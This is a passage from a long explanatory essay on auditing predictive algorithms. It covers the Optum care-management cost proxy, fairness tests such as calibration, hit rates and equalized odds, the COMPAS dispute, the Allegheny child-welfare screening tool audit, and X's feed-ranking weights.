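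NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, responded to the draft in September. According to its response, *NLOS*, the draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score centred on need, which would include measures such as quality of life alongside the risk of death, as well as a calculator open to patients and others and an appeals process. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Derek Manas, the medical director for transplantation, announced that the committee had finished its review and would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 article on implausible output, is one of the two people leading the implementation.

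Until the new scheme starts, the old score remains in use. PSC Support complained that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. It wants transplant centres to keep choosing who receives the livers that the score doesn't allocate, because doctors have used these livers to shorten the wait for patients whom the score ranks low.

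## A US hospital care programme: comparing groups at the same risk score

The US hospital programme that Narayanan and colleagues compare with the liver score used spending as its target variable, which left out illness that nobody had paid to treat. American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such software was scoring about 200 million people a year in 2019.

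In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used products, Impact Pro from Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. They had no contact with the company until they had finished. They worked with a large academic hospital that used the software, and its records gave them the inputs, scores, target variable and what happened to the patients afterwards.

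### Equal scores, unequal health

The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Each year the software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. This data included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

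The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, differences of that size correspond to 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively. These measurements matter because a count of conditions depends on diagnosis, so it understates the gap if Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed.

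The software, however, predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until the next patient on each side was equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure, which was widely repeated in the press, is an upper bound. The simulation never brings in sicker white patients from below the cut-off, as ranking everyone by number of conditions would. It also uses conditions recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, data that no real model could have in advance.

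### How a forecast of spending discounts illness

The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs and used total medical spending over the coming year as a proxy for need. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including poor transport, appointments that conflict with work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

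The software used the previous year's insurance claims as input, but not race. Patients who had received little care for their illnesses were likely to receive little the next year too, so an accurate model of spending would predict low spending for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chronic condition adds $3,000 a year in spending for patients who get all the care they need, and $2,400 for patients who face obstacles to care. If the programme admits everyone with predicted spending of at least $12,000, patients in the first group need four conditions to qualify and patients in the second need five. If the benefit of the programme is proportional to the number of conditions, the scarce-goods rule implies that a unit of benefit to someone in the second group counts 4/5 as much as the same benefit to someone in the first.

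The same arithmetic gives a similar result for the real programme. At its automatic cut-off, 4.8 conditions in a Black patient got the same priority as 3.8 in a white patient, so the implied weight is 3.8 / 4.8, or about 0.79. This figure depends heavily on the assumption about benefit, because nobody had measured the programme's treatment effects. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the developers assumed the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most. If benefit means money saved, and savings are proportional to predicted spending, the same decisions imply equal weights.

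This mechanism is not specific to race. Anyone who gets less care than they need, for instance because they live far from a hospital, would have to be sicker to reach the same score. The weight appears to have been unintended. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

### Retraining the model on other targets

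The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and training method and changing only the target variable. One model predicted total spending, one predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

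| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of avoidable spending | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. Accuracy changed much less, so a developer who compared only the accuracy figures might have thought the choice of target didn't matter. An auditor can use this method without access to the original model if they have similar data and can measure the alternative outcomes. The comparison shows who gains and loses under each target, but someone still has to decide which target suits the programme.

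The hospital's doctors could have corrected the scores, since they saw patients' records and had a say in who enrolled. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random from each score band would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. The doctors seem to have corrected very little, although administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't isolate their judgement.

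### The response since 2019

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that they hoped to put such changes into a future version of the product.

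Optum was less conciliatory in public. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", saying the cost model was only one of many pieces of information hospitals should use, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This fairly describes how the company meant hospitals to use the product, but it is a weak defence of the outcome at this hospital, where the score alone could identify a patient for the programme and doctors barely changed the racial mix.

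Another developer, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), used the same definition of bias to test two of its models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It found no indication of racial bias in the models, which rely on diagnoses. Routine checking has developed more slowly. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for assessing whether models already in use would worsen health disparities.

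In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The letter described the results as unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The state's 2024 guidance on AI in insurance requires companies to test for bias. But Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes the guidance as covering underwriting and pricing, which would leave out selecting patients for extra care.

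Federal policy moved in the same direction and then partly reversed. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It also requires organisations to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk that their use leads to discrimination. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argued in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that this duty should apply to every tool, because bias can arise without such an input. The Optum case supports this argument. The software excluded race, and a hospital would have had to examine it only because it used age and sex, which the law also protects. A cost model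 without those inputs could produce the same gap and fall outside the duty.

A court struck out parts of the rule in October 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate-impact liability under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact means that a policy is neutral on its face but hits one group harder, as the cost proxy did. Under Title VI, the department will now treat statistical gaps only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The change could also affect Section 1557, which the Milbank Memorial Fund describes as following the same disparate-impact model. A hospital that adopted a cost-based score in good faith would therefore face less legal risk from an audit like this one than in 2019.

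### Calibration by group

The comparison at equal scores is a calibration test. A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

**average outcome at score r in group A = average outcome at score r in group B, for every r**

Patient groups with the same Optum risk score had similar spending but different levels of illness. An auditor who tests a model only against its own target variable checks its predictions but learns nothing about the value judgement involved in choosing that target.

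Calibration also does not restrict how a system uses a score. A lender could use perfectly calibrated default probabilities and still refuse applicants from one group at a 10% risk of default and applicants from another only at 20%. Several other tests therefore cover decisions.

### One threshold, different hit rates

The outcome test, or hit-rate test, comes from the economics of discrimination. It compares how often decisions turn out to be right in each group. If police search drivers from one group on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often, so a lower hit rate suggests officers applied a lower threshold to that group.

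The reasoning fails because the hit rate is an average over everyone selected, including people far above the threshold, while the threshold determines how strong the case must be for the last person selected. This problem is called infra-marginality.

Suppose a clinic scans every patient whose risk of a disease exceeds 25%. It uses the same threshold for two groups of 1,000 patients, and its risk estimates are perfectly calibrated.

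| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk (not scanned) | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with a 30% risk (scanned) | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with a 70% risk (scanned) | 100 | 400 |
| **Scanned patients who have the disease** | **190 of 500 (38%)** | **310 of 500 (62%)** |
| Healthy patients whom the clinic scans | 310 of 760 (41%) | 190 of 640 (30%) |
| Sick patients whom the clinic misses | 50 of 240 (21%) | 50 of 360 (14%) |

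The clinic treats three false alarms as equal to one missed case in both groups, but its hit rates are 38% for Group A and 62% for Group B. The rates differ only because more of Group B's scanned patients are at very high risk. An auditor who relied on the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the clinic scans Group A on much weaker grounds.

The test can also miss real differences. If the clinic scanned everyone in Group B, including the patients with a 10% risk, the group's hit rate would fall to 360 in 1,000, or 36%. That is close to Group A's 38%, so the clinic would appear to treat the groups equally. But scanning people at 10% is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least as bad as nine false alarms. So the clinic would be giving missed cases in Group B at least three times the weight it gives them in Group A.

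The threshold test addresses this problem by estimating the thresholds. Statisticians developed it to study police searches, where an auditor can see how many drivers the police searched and how many searches found something, but not how suspicious each driver looked. The method assumes that the distribution of risk in each group has a particular shape. It then finds the distributions and thresholds that best reproduce the search rates and the share of searches that found something across many police departments.

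The estimated threshold depends heavily on the assumed shape of the risk distribution. In the example, an auditor without the risk estimates would see that the clinic scanned half of Group A and found the disease in 38% of those scanned. Those figures fit the true threshold of 25%, but they would also fit a threshold of 35% if every scanned patient had a risk of 38%. Data from more clinics help only if the clinics have enough in common for the model to use one as evidence about another.

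The hospital audit avoided this difficulty because the researchers had the scores and knew the cut-offs. They compared Black and white patients at the 97th percentile, the margin of automatic selection, rather than comparing averages over everyone selected. They didn't need to estimate thresholds, since the hospital applied the same one to everybody. Infra-marginality therefore cannot explain why Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 conditions compared with 3.8.

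### The COMPAS dispute and the cost of equal error rates

Auditors often compare error rates too. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. A system satisfies equalized odds, a term used in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* and other work on fairness, if both rates are equal across groups. The clinic fails this test as well, despite its single threshold and calibrated estimates.

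The best-known argument over error rates concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to get a high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups, and each side's figures were right.

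Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reanalyse the data, counting a score above 4 as high. They also simulate lowering every Black defendant's score by one point and raising every white defendant's by one. The first two rows of the table give their results. The error rates in the other two rows follow from these results and the share of each group who reoffended within two years (52% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants).

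| | Original scores: Black / white | Adjusted scores: Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with high scores | 59% / 35% | 49% / 47% |
| High scorers who reoffended | 64% / 60% | 67% / 55% |
| Non-reoffenders with high scores (false positives) | 44% / 23% | 34% / 35% |
| Reoffenders without high scores (false negatives) | 27% / 48% | 37% / 35% |

The adjustment almost equalises both error rates, but it widens the gap in the hit rate from 4 points to 12. This conflict is mathematical. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, h is the hit rate among high scorers, and s is the share of reoffenders with high scores, then

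false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × s.

When p differs between two groups but h and s are each the same in both, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial, such as a perfect predictor, for which h is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

The adjustment also changes the value weights. A Black defendant now needs an original score of at least 6 to be classed as high risk, while a white defendant needs at least 4. If the original scores correspond to the same risk for both groups, the court accepts fewer false alarms per missed reoffender among Black defendants than among white ones.

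In the example, the clinic would have to scan about 79 of the 500 Group B patients with a 10% risk to raise that group's false positive rate to Group A's 41%. Scanning some but not all of them makes sense only if a missed case in Group B is exactly as bad as nine false alarms, while one in Group A is still as bad as three. The extra scans would also widen the gap in missed cases, because Group B's rate would fall from 14% to 12% while Group A's stayed at 21%.

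Different cost ratios are not necessarily unjust. A court might think that wrongly detaining someone does more harm in a community that has already lost many people to prison. The target variable may also be faulty, as it was in the hospital programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely police watch each group. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, Black defendants have a lower risk of offending than other defendants with the same risk of arrest, so different score thresholds could amount to the same threshold for offending. A court that adjusts its thresholds for either reason should say which, because evidence about policing could refute the argument about measurement but not the argument about harm.

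### Can a profit-maximiser pass every test?

Kasy and Abebe's more basic objection is that these tests make the decision-maker's objective the standard of fairness. The tests check whether people of equal merit get equal treatment, and Kasy and Abebe use "merit" to mean whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer or reoffending for a court.

Their proof uses the example of a company that hires anyone whose merit exceeds the cost of hiring them. Suppose merit is either 0 or 1, the cost is between the two, and the company predicts merit perfectly. It hires everyone with merit 1 and nobody else. The average merit of the people it hires is 1 in every group, so it passes the outcome test. It makes no errors, so its error rates are also equal across groups. It would pass even if one group got hardly any jobs because that group had worse schools.

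If the hospital software predicted spending perfectly, it would pass any test of whether it correctly identified expensive patients, but it would still rank sicker Black patients below healthier white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

Mathematically, though, the objection is narrower than it sounds. In another example from the same paper, merit ranges from 0 to 3 in one group and is either 1 or 2 in the other, with each value equally common within its group. Hiring costs 0.7, so a company with perfect information hires everyone with merit of 1 or above. Its recruits' average merit is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so infra-marginality again makes it fail the outcome test, even though it predicts perfectly, maximises profit and applies one threshold. Companies with imperfect predictions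 can fail for the same reason, or because their data mismeasure merit. A profit-maximiser is therefore not guaranteed to pass in practice, but whether it passes may have little to do with whether its objective is good.

An auditor can also reject the owner's definition of merit. Obermeyer and colleagues ran an ordinary calibration test with illness in place of spending, and the software failed. They had good grounds for the replacement, because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. An insurer that openly said it only wanted to cut costs would be harder to criticise in this way, because the auditor would have to argue, separately from the test, that the insurer ought to care about illness.

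Kasy and Abebe propose examining how a system affects the outcomes that matter to the people subject to it, and who chooses its objective. They illustrate the difference by estimating time in jail under three versions of the COMPAS scores. The average gap between Black and white defendants is about 23 days with the original scores and about 12 with the adjusted scores. The third version predicts reoffending perfectly and so passes the outcome test, but the gap is still about 23 days. Jail time also becomes much more unequal overall, as the range covering the middle half of defendants widens from 25 days to 60.

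The paper describes inequality between and within racial groups as rising at each step. Its figures support this for the change from adjusted to original scores. With perfect prediction, the racial gap stays about the same (23.5 days before and 23.0 after), and only the overall spread increases. The estimates also assume that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both a defendant's score and their time in jail, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Some people would also welcome part of the extra inequality, because it comes from giving the lowest scores to people who will not reoffend and the highest to people who will. The simulation does establish the central point, that a system can pass a fairness test perfectly and leave a racial gap in jail time unchanged.

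Welfare weights can express the same disagreement. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, ask what weights on people would make a lender's decisions best for society. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, but a loan would benefit the poorer one twice as much as the richer one. A lender that ranks by score gives them equal priority. That is best for society only if a unit of benefit to the richer applicant counts twice as much as the same benefit to the poorer one.

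## The Allegheny child-welfare screening tool: reading design choices from the inside

The researchers who audited the hospital software trained a model three times, changing only its target variable each time. In Pennsylvania, auditors of a child-welfare tool applied the same method to smaller design choices, such as how to combine the scores of several children in one family. The county that runs the tool gave them data and coefficients.

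Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, call screeners decide with a supervisor whether to send an investigator. These discretionary reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Since August 2016, screeners have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

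### How a probability becomes a recommendation

The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Its designers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, released a second version in 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they used 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after reports made between 2010 and 2014. Their statistical method kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. These draw on earlier reports, jail records, juvenile probation and the use of publicly funded mental health services, but not race.

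Screeners don't see the probabilities. The tool converts each one into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the child records in the historical data. It scores every child in the household, including those the caller didn't mention as victims, and keeps only the highest score. Under the 2019 rules, this led to one of three results:

- **High-risk protocol (24% of reports):** the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger. The county investigates by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must justify it in writing.
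- **Low-risk protocol (4%):** every score is below 11 and every child is at least 12. The tool recommends closing the report. The county later extended this to scores up to 12 and children as young as 7.
- **No protocol (72%):** the screener sees the number and decides.

County leaders said they cared most about deaths and near-deaths from abuse, so the designers set the first version's cut-off for default investigation to catch as many of these as possible. The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that the top category, with 24% of reports, included 60 of 123 such cases, about twice as many as a random selection of that size would. About 22% of the children in this category were placed in foster care within two years. The rule therefore meant investigating about 3.5 children who stayed at home for each child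 removed, and presumably more near the cut-off, where the risk is lower. This ratio doesn't quite give the relative weight of a false alarm and a missed case, because an investigation can help a child who stays at home.

### What the county handed over

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose statistical work has been used by truth commissions and tribunals. They published the results in 2023 in the ACLU report *The Devil is in the Details*.

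The county gave the auditors nearly the same historical records that the developers had used, without names and with about 800 variables. It also supplied the coefficients of several versions of the tool, three months of live data from early 2021, and information about the third version's design. It did not provide training or live data for the first and third versions, so the auditors concentrated on the model in use in July 2021, an update of the second version that they call 2.1.

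The auditors changed one design choice at a time and kept the rest fixed. In some tests they combined the model's existing predictions differently. In others they removed a group of variables and retrained the model by the developers' procedure. They checked which families each new version labelled high risk and how accurate it was. Their main measure of accuracy was the one the developers had used, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the auditors' baseline model reached 0.739.

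If a design change barely affects accuracy but alters which families the tool flags, accuracy alone can't explain the original choice. Either the designers had another reason for it or nobody considered the alternative. Black-box access would have let auditors vary a family's details, as patients did with the liver calculator, but retraining the tool requires the data.

### One score for the whole family

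The audit illustrates the household rule with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, but the 15-year-old's score places the whole family under the high-risk protocol.

In the historical data, this protocol would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. A household counts as Black if the records list at least one person in it as Black. When each child was scored separately, the two groups had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Family size doesn't explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

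Taking the maximum gives all the weight to the child at highest risk. Considering every child is reasonable, because an investigator visits the whole household and the county had a policy of assessing all the children before it had the tool. But the maximum isn't the obvious way to do it. Suppose one family has a single child with a 30% risk of removal and another has three children with a 20% risk each. The maximum ranks the first family higher, while adding up the risks ranks the second higher, by 0.6 expected removals to 0.3. The audit's alternatives, such as using only the alleged victim's score, would lower large families' scores or leave them unchanged, whereas adding up the risks would give those families higher priority.

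The scale is harder to defend because it ranks children against other children, but screeners use it to judge households. In the child records, 15% score 18 or more, but 24% of reports fell under the high-risk protocol. If siblings' scores were independent, 15% of one-child families would have a score that high, compared with 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, of families with three children. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real effect is smaller. The designers could have kept using each household's highest score but ranked it against other households' highest scores. With the same cut-off of 18, fewer reports would have led to an investigation by default, so the choice of scale also affected how many false alarms the county would accept.

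The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured it for households, which is how the county uses the tool, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. The auditors measured how the household rule affects labels and accuracy, but their objection that it makes families "risky by association" is a moral argument. Someone who thinks one child in danger is reason enough to visit could accept every figure and still prefer to use the maximum score.

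### Court and mental health records

The second finding concerns the county's aim of using as much information as possible. Many of the records come from public agencies that deal with Black families more often:

| Household has ever had a record of | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

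Retraining the model without the juvenile probation data reduced the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with a probation record, the share that the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Removing the mental health variables made little difference to accuracy either. Removing both groups together with the "ever" variables described below reduced the AUC by less than 0.01.

The value weight here is how much accuracy is worth compared with the burden on families who have such records. The developers chose the simplest model whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. They were willing to give up a little accuracy for simplicity, but their procedure gave no weight to who would bear the extra investigations.

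The deleted records may contain predictive information even if AUC falls only slightly without them, because correlated variables can make up for much of what a model loses when one variable is removed. AUC also averages over every possible cut-off, while the high-risk protocol depends on one. A county considering the change would need to know how many of the children whom courts later removed from their homes would have their scores drop below 18.

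For mental health, the auditors also compared people who matched on every variable the model used except whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services. Those with such a record scored up to 3 points higher, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. Treatment through a private insurer usually doesn't appear in these databases, so two parents with the same illness can get different scores because of who paid for their care. The US Justice Department became concerned about the effect on parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*.

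The audit measured the racial gap in the records and how much AUC fell without them, but it relied on other research for the claim that the gap reflects biased policing. That claim matters because the case for deleting a variable is much stronger if the variable reflects where police patrol than if it reflects danger to children.

### Features that families cannot change

Some variables record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent can't remove these records, even if a charge never led to a conviction. By contrast, state rules require unfounded maltreatment reports to be deleted from the county's system after one year and 120 days. The tool then stops counting those reports, but it can still count an old, unrelated arrest.

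Retraining without the "ever" variables again reduced the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among reports with five or more individual records, the original model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. The new model narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Most of the gap remained, as one would expect if other variables contain much of the same information.

The value weight here is how much an old event should count against a family that may have changed since. The audit measured how many families these variables affect and how little accuracy they add. It also argued, without trying to measure it, that people should have some way to improve or contest their score. A county that accepts that argument could delete the variables or make them expire after a set number of years, as the state already does for unfounded reports.

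### Are design decisions policy decisions?

The auditors argue more broadly that choices like these are policy decisions, although the people making them regard them as technical. They quote a footnote in the 2017 report where the developers describe a threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary" and say it came from trial and error. That threshold could have determined whether a family's psychiatric diagnoses or use of benefits affected its chance of an investigation. US law forbids agencies to act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. The auditors cite Mulligan and Bamberger, who argue that agencies avoid this requirement when they let an outside developer's choices serve as policy.

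The county treated some choices as more than technical. It held public meetings, published the tool's methods and commissioned an ethics review. In 2017 the developers also ran a test much like the auditors' on the most sensitive variable, race. With race in the model, 22.6% of the children in the top category entered foster care within two years, and 56% of the category was Black. Without it, the figures were 22.3% and 51%. Both versions caught the same share of deaths and near-deaths, so the developers recommended leaving race out and described the decision as a trade-off between precision and concern about racial bias. The auditors in effect question why the developers didn't run the same comparison for jail, probation and mental health records.

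A county cannot publicly debate every line of code. Changing one design choice at a time helps identify the choices that deserve debate by showing which ones alter who gets investigated. This method can miss choices that matter only in combination, and it covers only the alternatives that someone thinks to test.

### The county's case for the tool

Dare and Gambrill's ethics review, *Ethical Analysis* (2017), argues that the tool's errors matter only in comparison with the errors screeners would make without it. The county's historical data give this argument some support. Before the tool was introduced, screeners closed a quarter of the reports it would have put in the highest category and investigated a quarter of those it would have put in the lowest, where fewer than 2% of children entered foster care within two years.

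Dare and Gambrill also distinguish the tool from predictive policing. Past searches can lead police to search the same young men again, whereas a high score from the tool leads to a home visit meant to assess the real risk and offer help. Their approval depends on trained staff and effective, adequately funded services. The department agrees in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), calling the tool more accurate and "inherently more transparent" than existing practice.

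Much of the disagreement between the county and the ACLU is about how much harm a false alarm does. If an investigation is mostly an offer of help, investigating a family unnecessarily does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. The ACLU uses the term "family regulation system" for child welfare and regards investigation as a harm in itself, one that falls most often on poor and Black families. Neither side estimated how much an unnecessary investigation harms a family, and without that estimate nobody can say whether 18 is the right cut-off.

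The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. Two of the developers have since contributed to a study of the tool's effects, but that study addresses a different question from the audit.

### What screeners do with the score

Screeners often disregard the tool. Under the first version, whose top category was labelled "mandatory", they investigated only 61% of the reports in that category and 31% of those in the lowest. In an early survey, 72% said they used the score at least occasionally and 11% said they always did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They could also judge the risk from the family's records and the caller's allegations.

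Their judgement also affects the racial gap. According to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others if it had acted alone and selected a similar number of reports. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to act alone. They compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

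Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. The gaps narrowed mostly among high-scoring reports, where the default applies. An earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers suggests this happened because the county began to identify more high-risk white children while investigating Black children slightly less often than before. So the high-risk label that the ACLU criticises seems to have made screeners' decisions more even across race.

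Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. Their result also depends on the assumption that the racial gap in screening would have stayed on the same path without it. For removals, the researchers also used abuse allegations as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them regardless of score, and got a similar result. Their claim that the tool reduced both false positives and false negatives is weaker evidence of benefit, because they measure errors by later removals, which the child-welfare system itself decides. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, *Better Together?* (2025), avoids this problem by using hospital records. Giving workers access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, though few of the families were Black and the tool had no default like Allegheny's.

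These results are compatible with the audit. The evaluations compare the tool with screeners working without it, while the audit compares it with other versions of itself. The tool could have narrowed the racial gap since 2016 and still flag more Black families than an almost equally accurate version would.

The county was still using the tool in 2026, and the most recent version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe is the third. The auditors believed in 2023 that several of the choices they had criticised also shaped this version, which includes psychiatric diagnoses that version 2.1 had left out. The third version still predicts court-ordered removal and shows screeners only the highest score in the household. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but does not explain that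 the data record this harm only when a judge orders the child's removal.

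## Social media feeds: published weights and experiments on what they favour

Allegheny County gave its auditors the coefficients of its tool, while X (called Twitter until July 2023) has published the weights in its ranking formula.

Like most large networks, X orders each user's feed by predicting what that user will do. For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

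**score = P(like) × w_like + P(reply) × w_reply + … + P(report) × w_report**

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. This is engagement-based ranking, where engagement means anything a user does in response to a post. As in the skater's choice about the ice, each outcome has a weight, and here the outcomes are the user's actions. Anything not on the list of actions, such as whether a reader learns something true, has a weight of zero.

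Twitter first published its weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives some of them, and *Understanding the X Algorithm*, by Tweet Hunter, a company that sells tools to X users, gives the rest. X released a new set on 13 August 2026, which Antipov (2026) reports in detail in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
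|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Asking to see less ("not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single weight of −74 covered muting, blocking and asking to see less. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them would not change the order of posts. A reply had the same weight as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 likes in August 2026.

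Suppose the 2023 formula ranks two posts for one user, a photo of a friend's garden and a jibe at a politician. The posts and probabilities are invented.

| Action and weight | Garden photo: probability | Garden photo: points | Political jibe: probability | Political jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply (13.5) | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Report (−369) | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
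| **Score** | | **0.235** | | **0.191** |

The garden photo ranks first only because the model puts the jibe's chance of being reported at one in a thousand. At one in two thousand, the jibe would have scored 0.376 and ranked first. With the August 2026 weights, which give replies less credit, the garden photo ranks first in both cases.

### Why the weight on reports is so large

As Antipov explains, the August weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes and reports a post has already collected. The average probability of a report is more than 1,000 times lower than that of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a large weight. When the weights came out, many users divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note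 to the code the next day. According to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a comment in the code says that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens.

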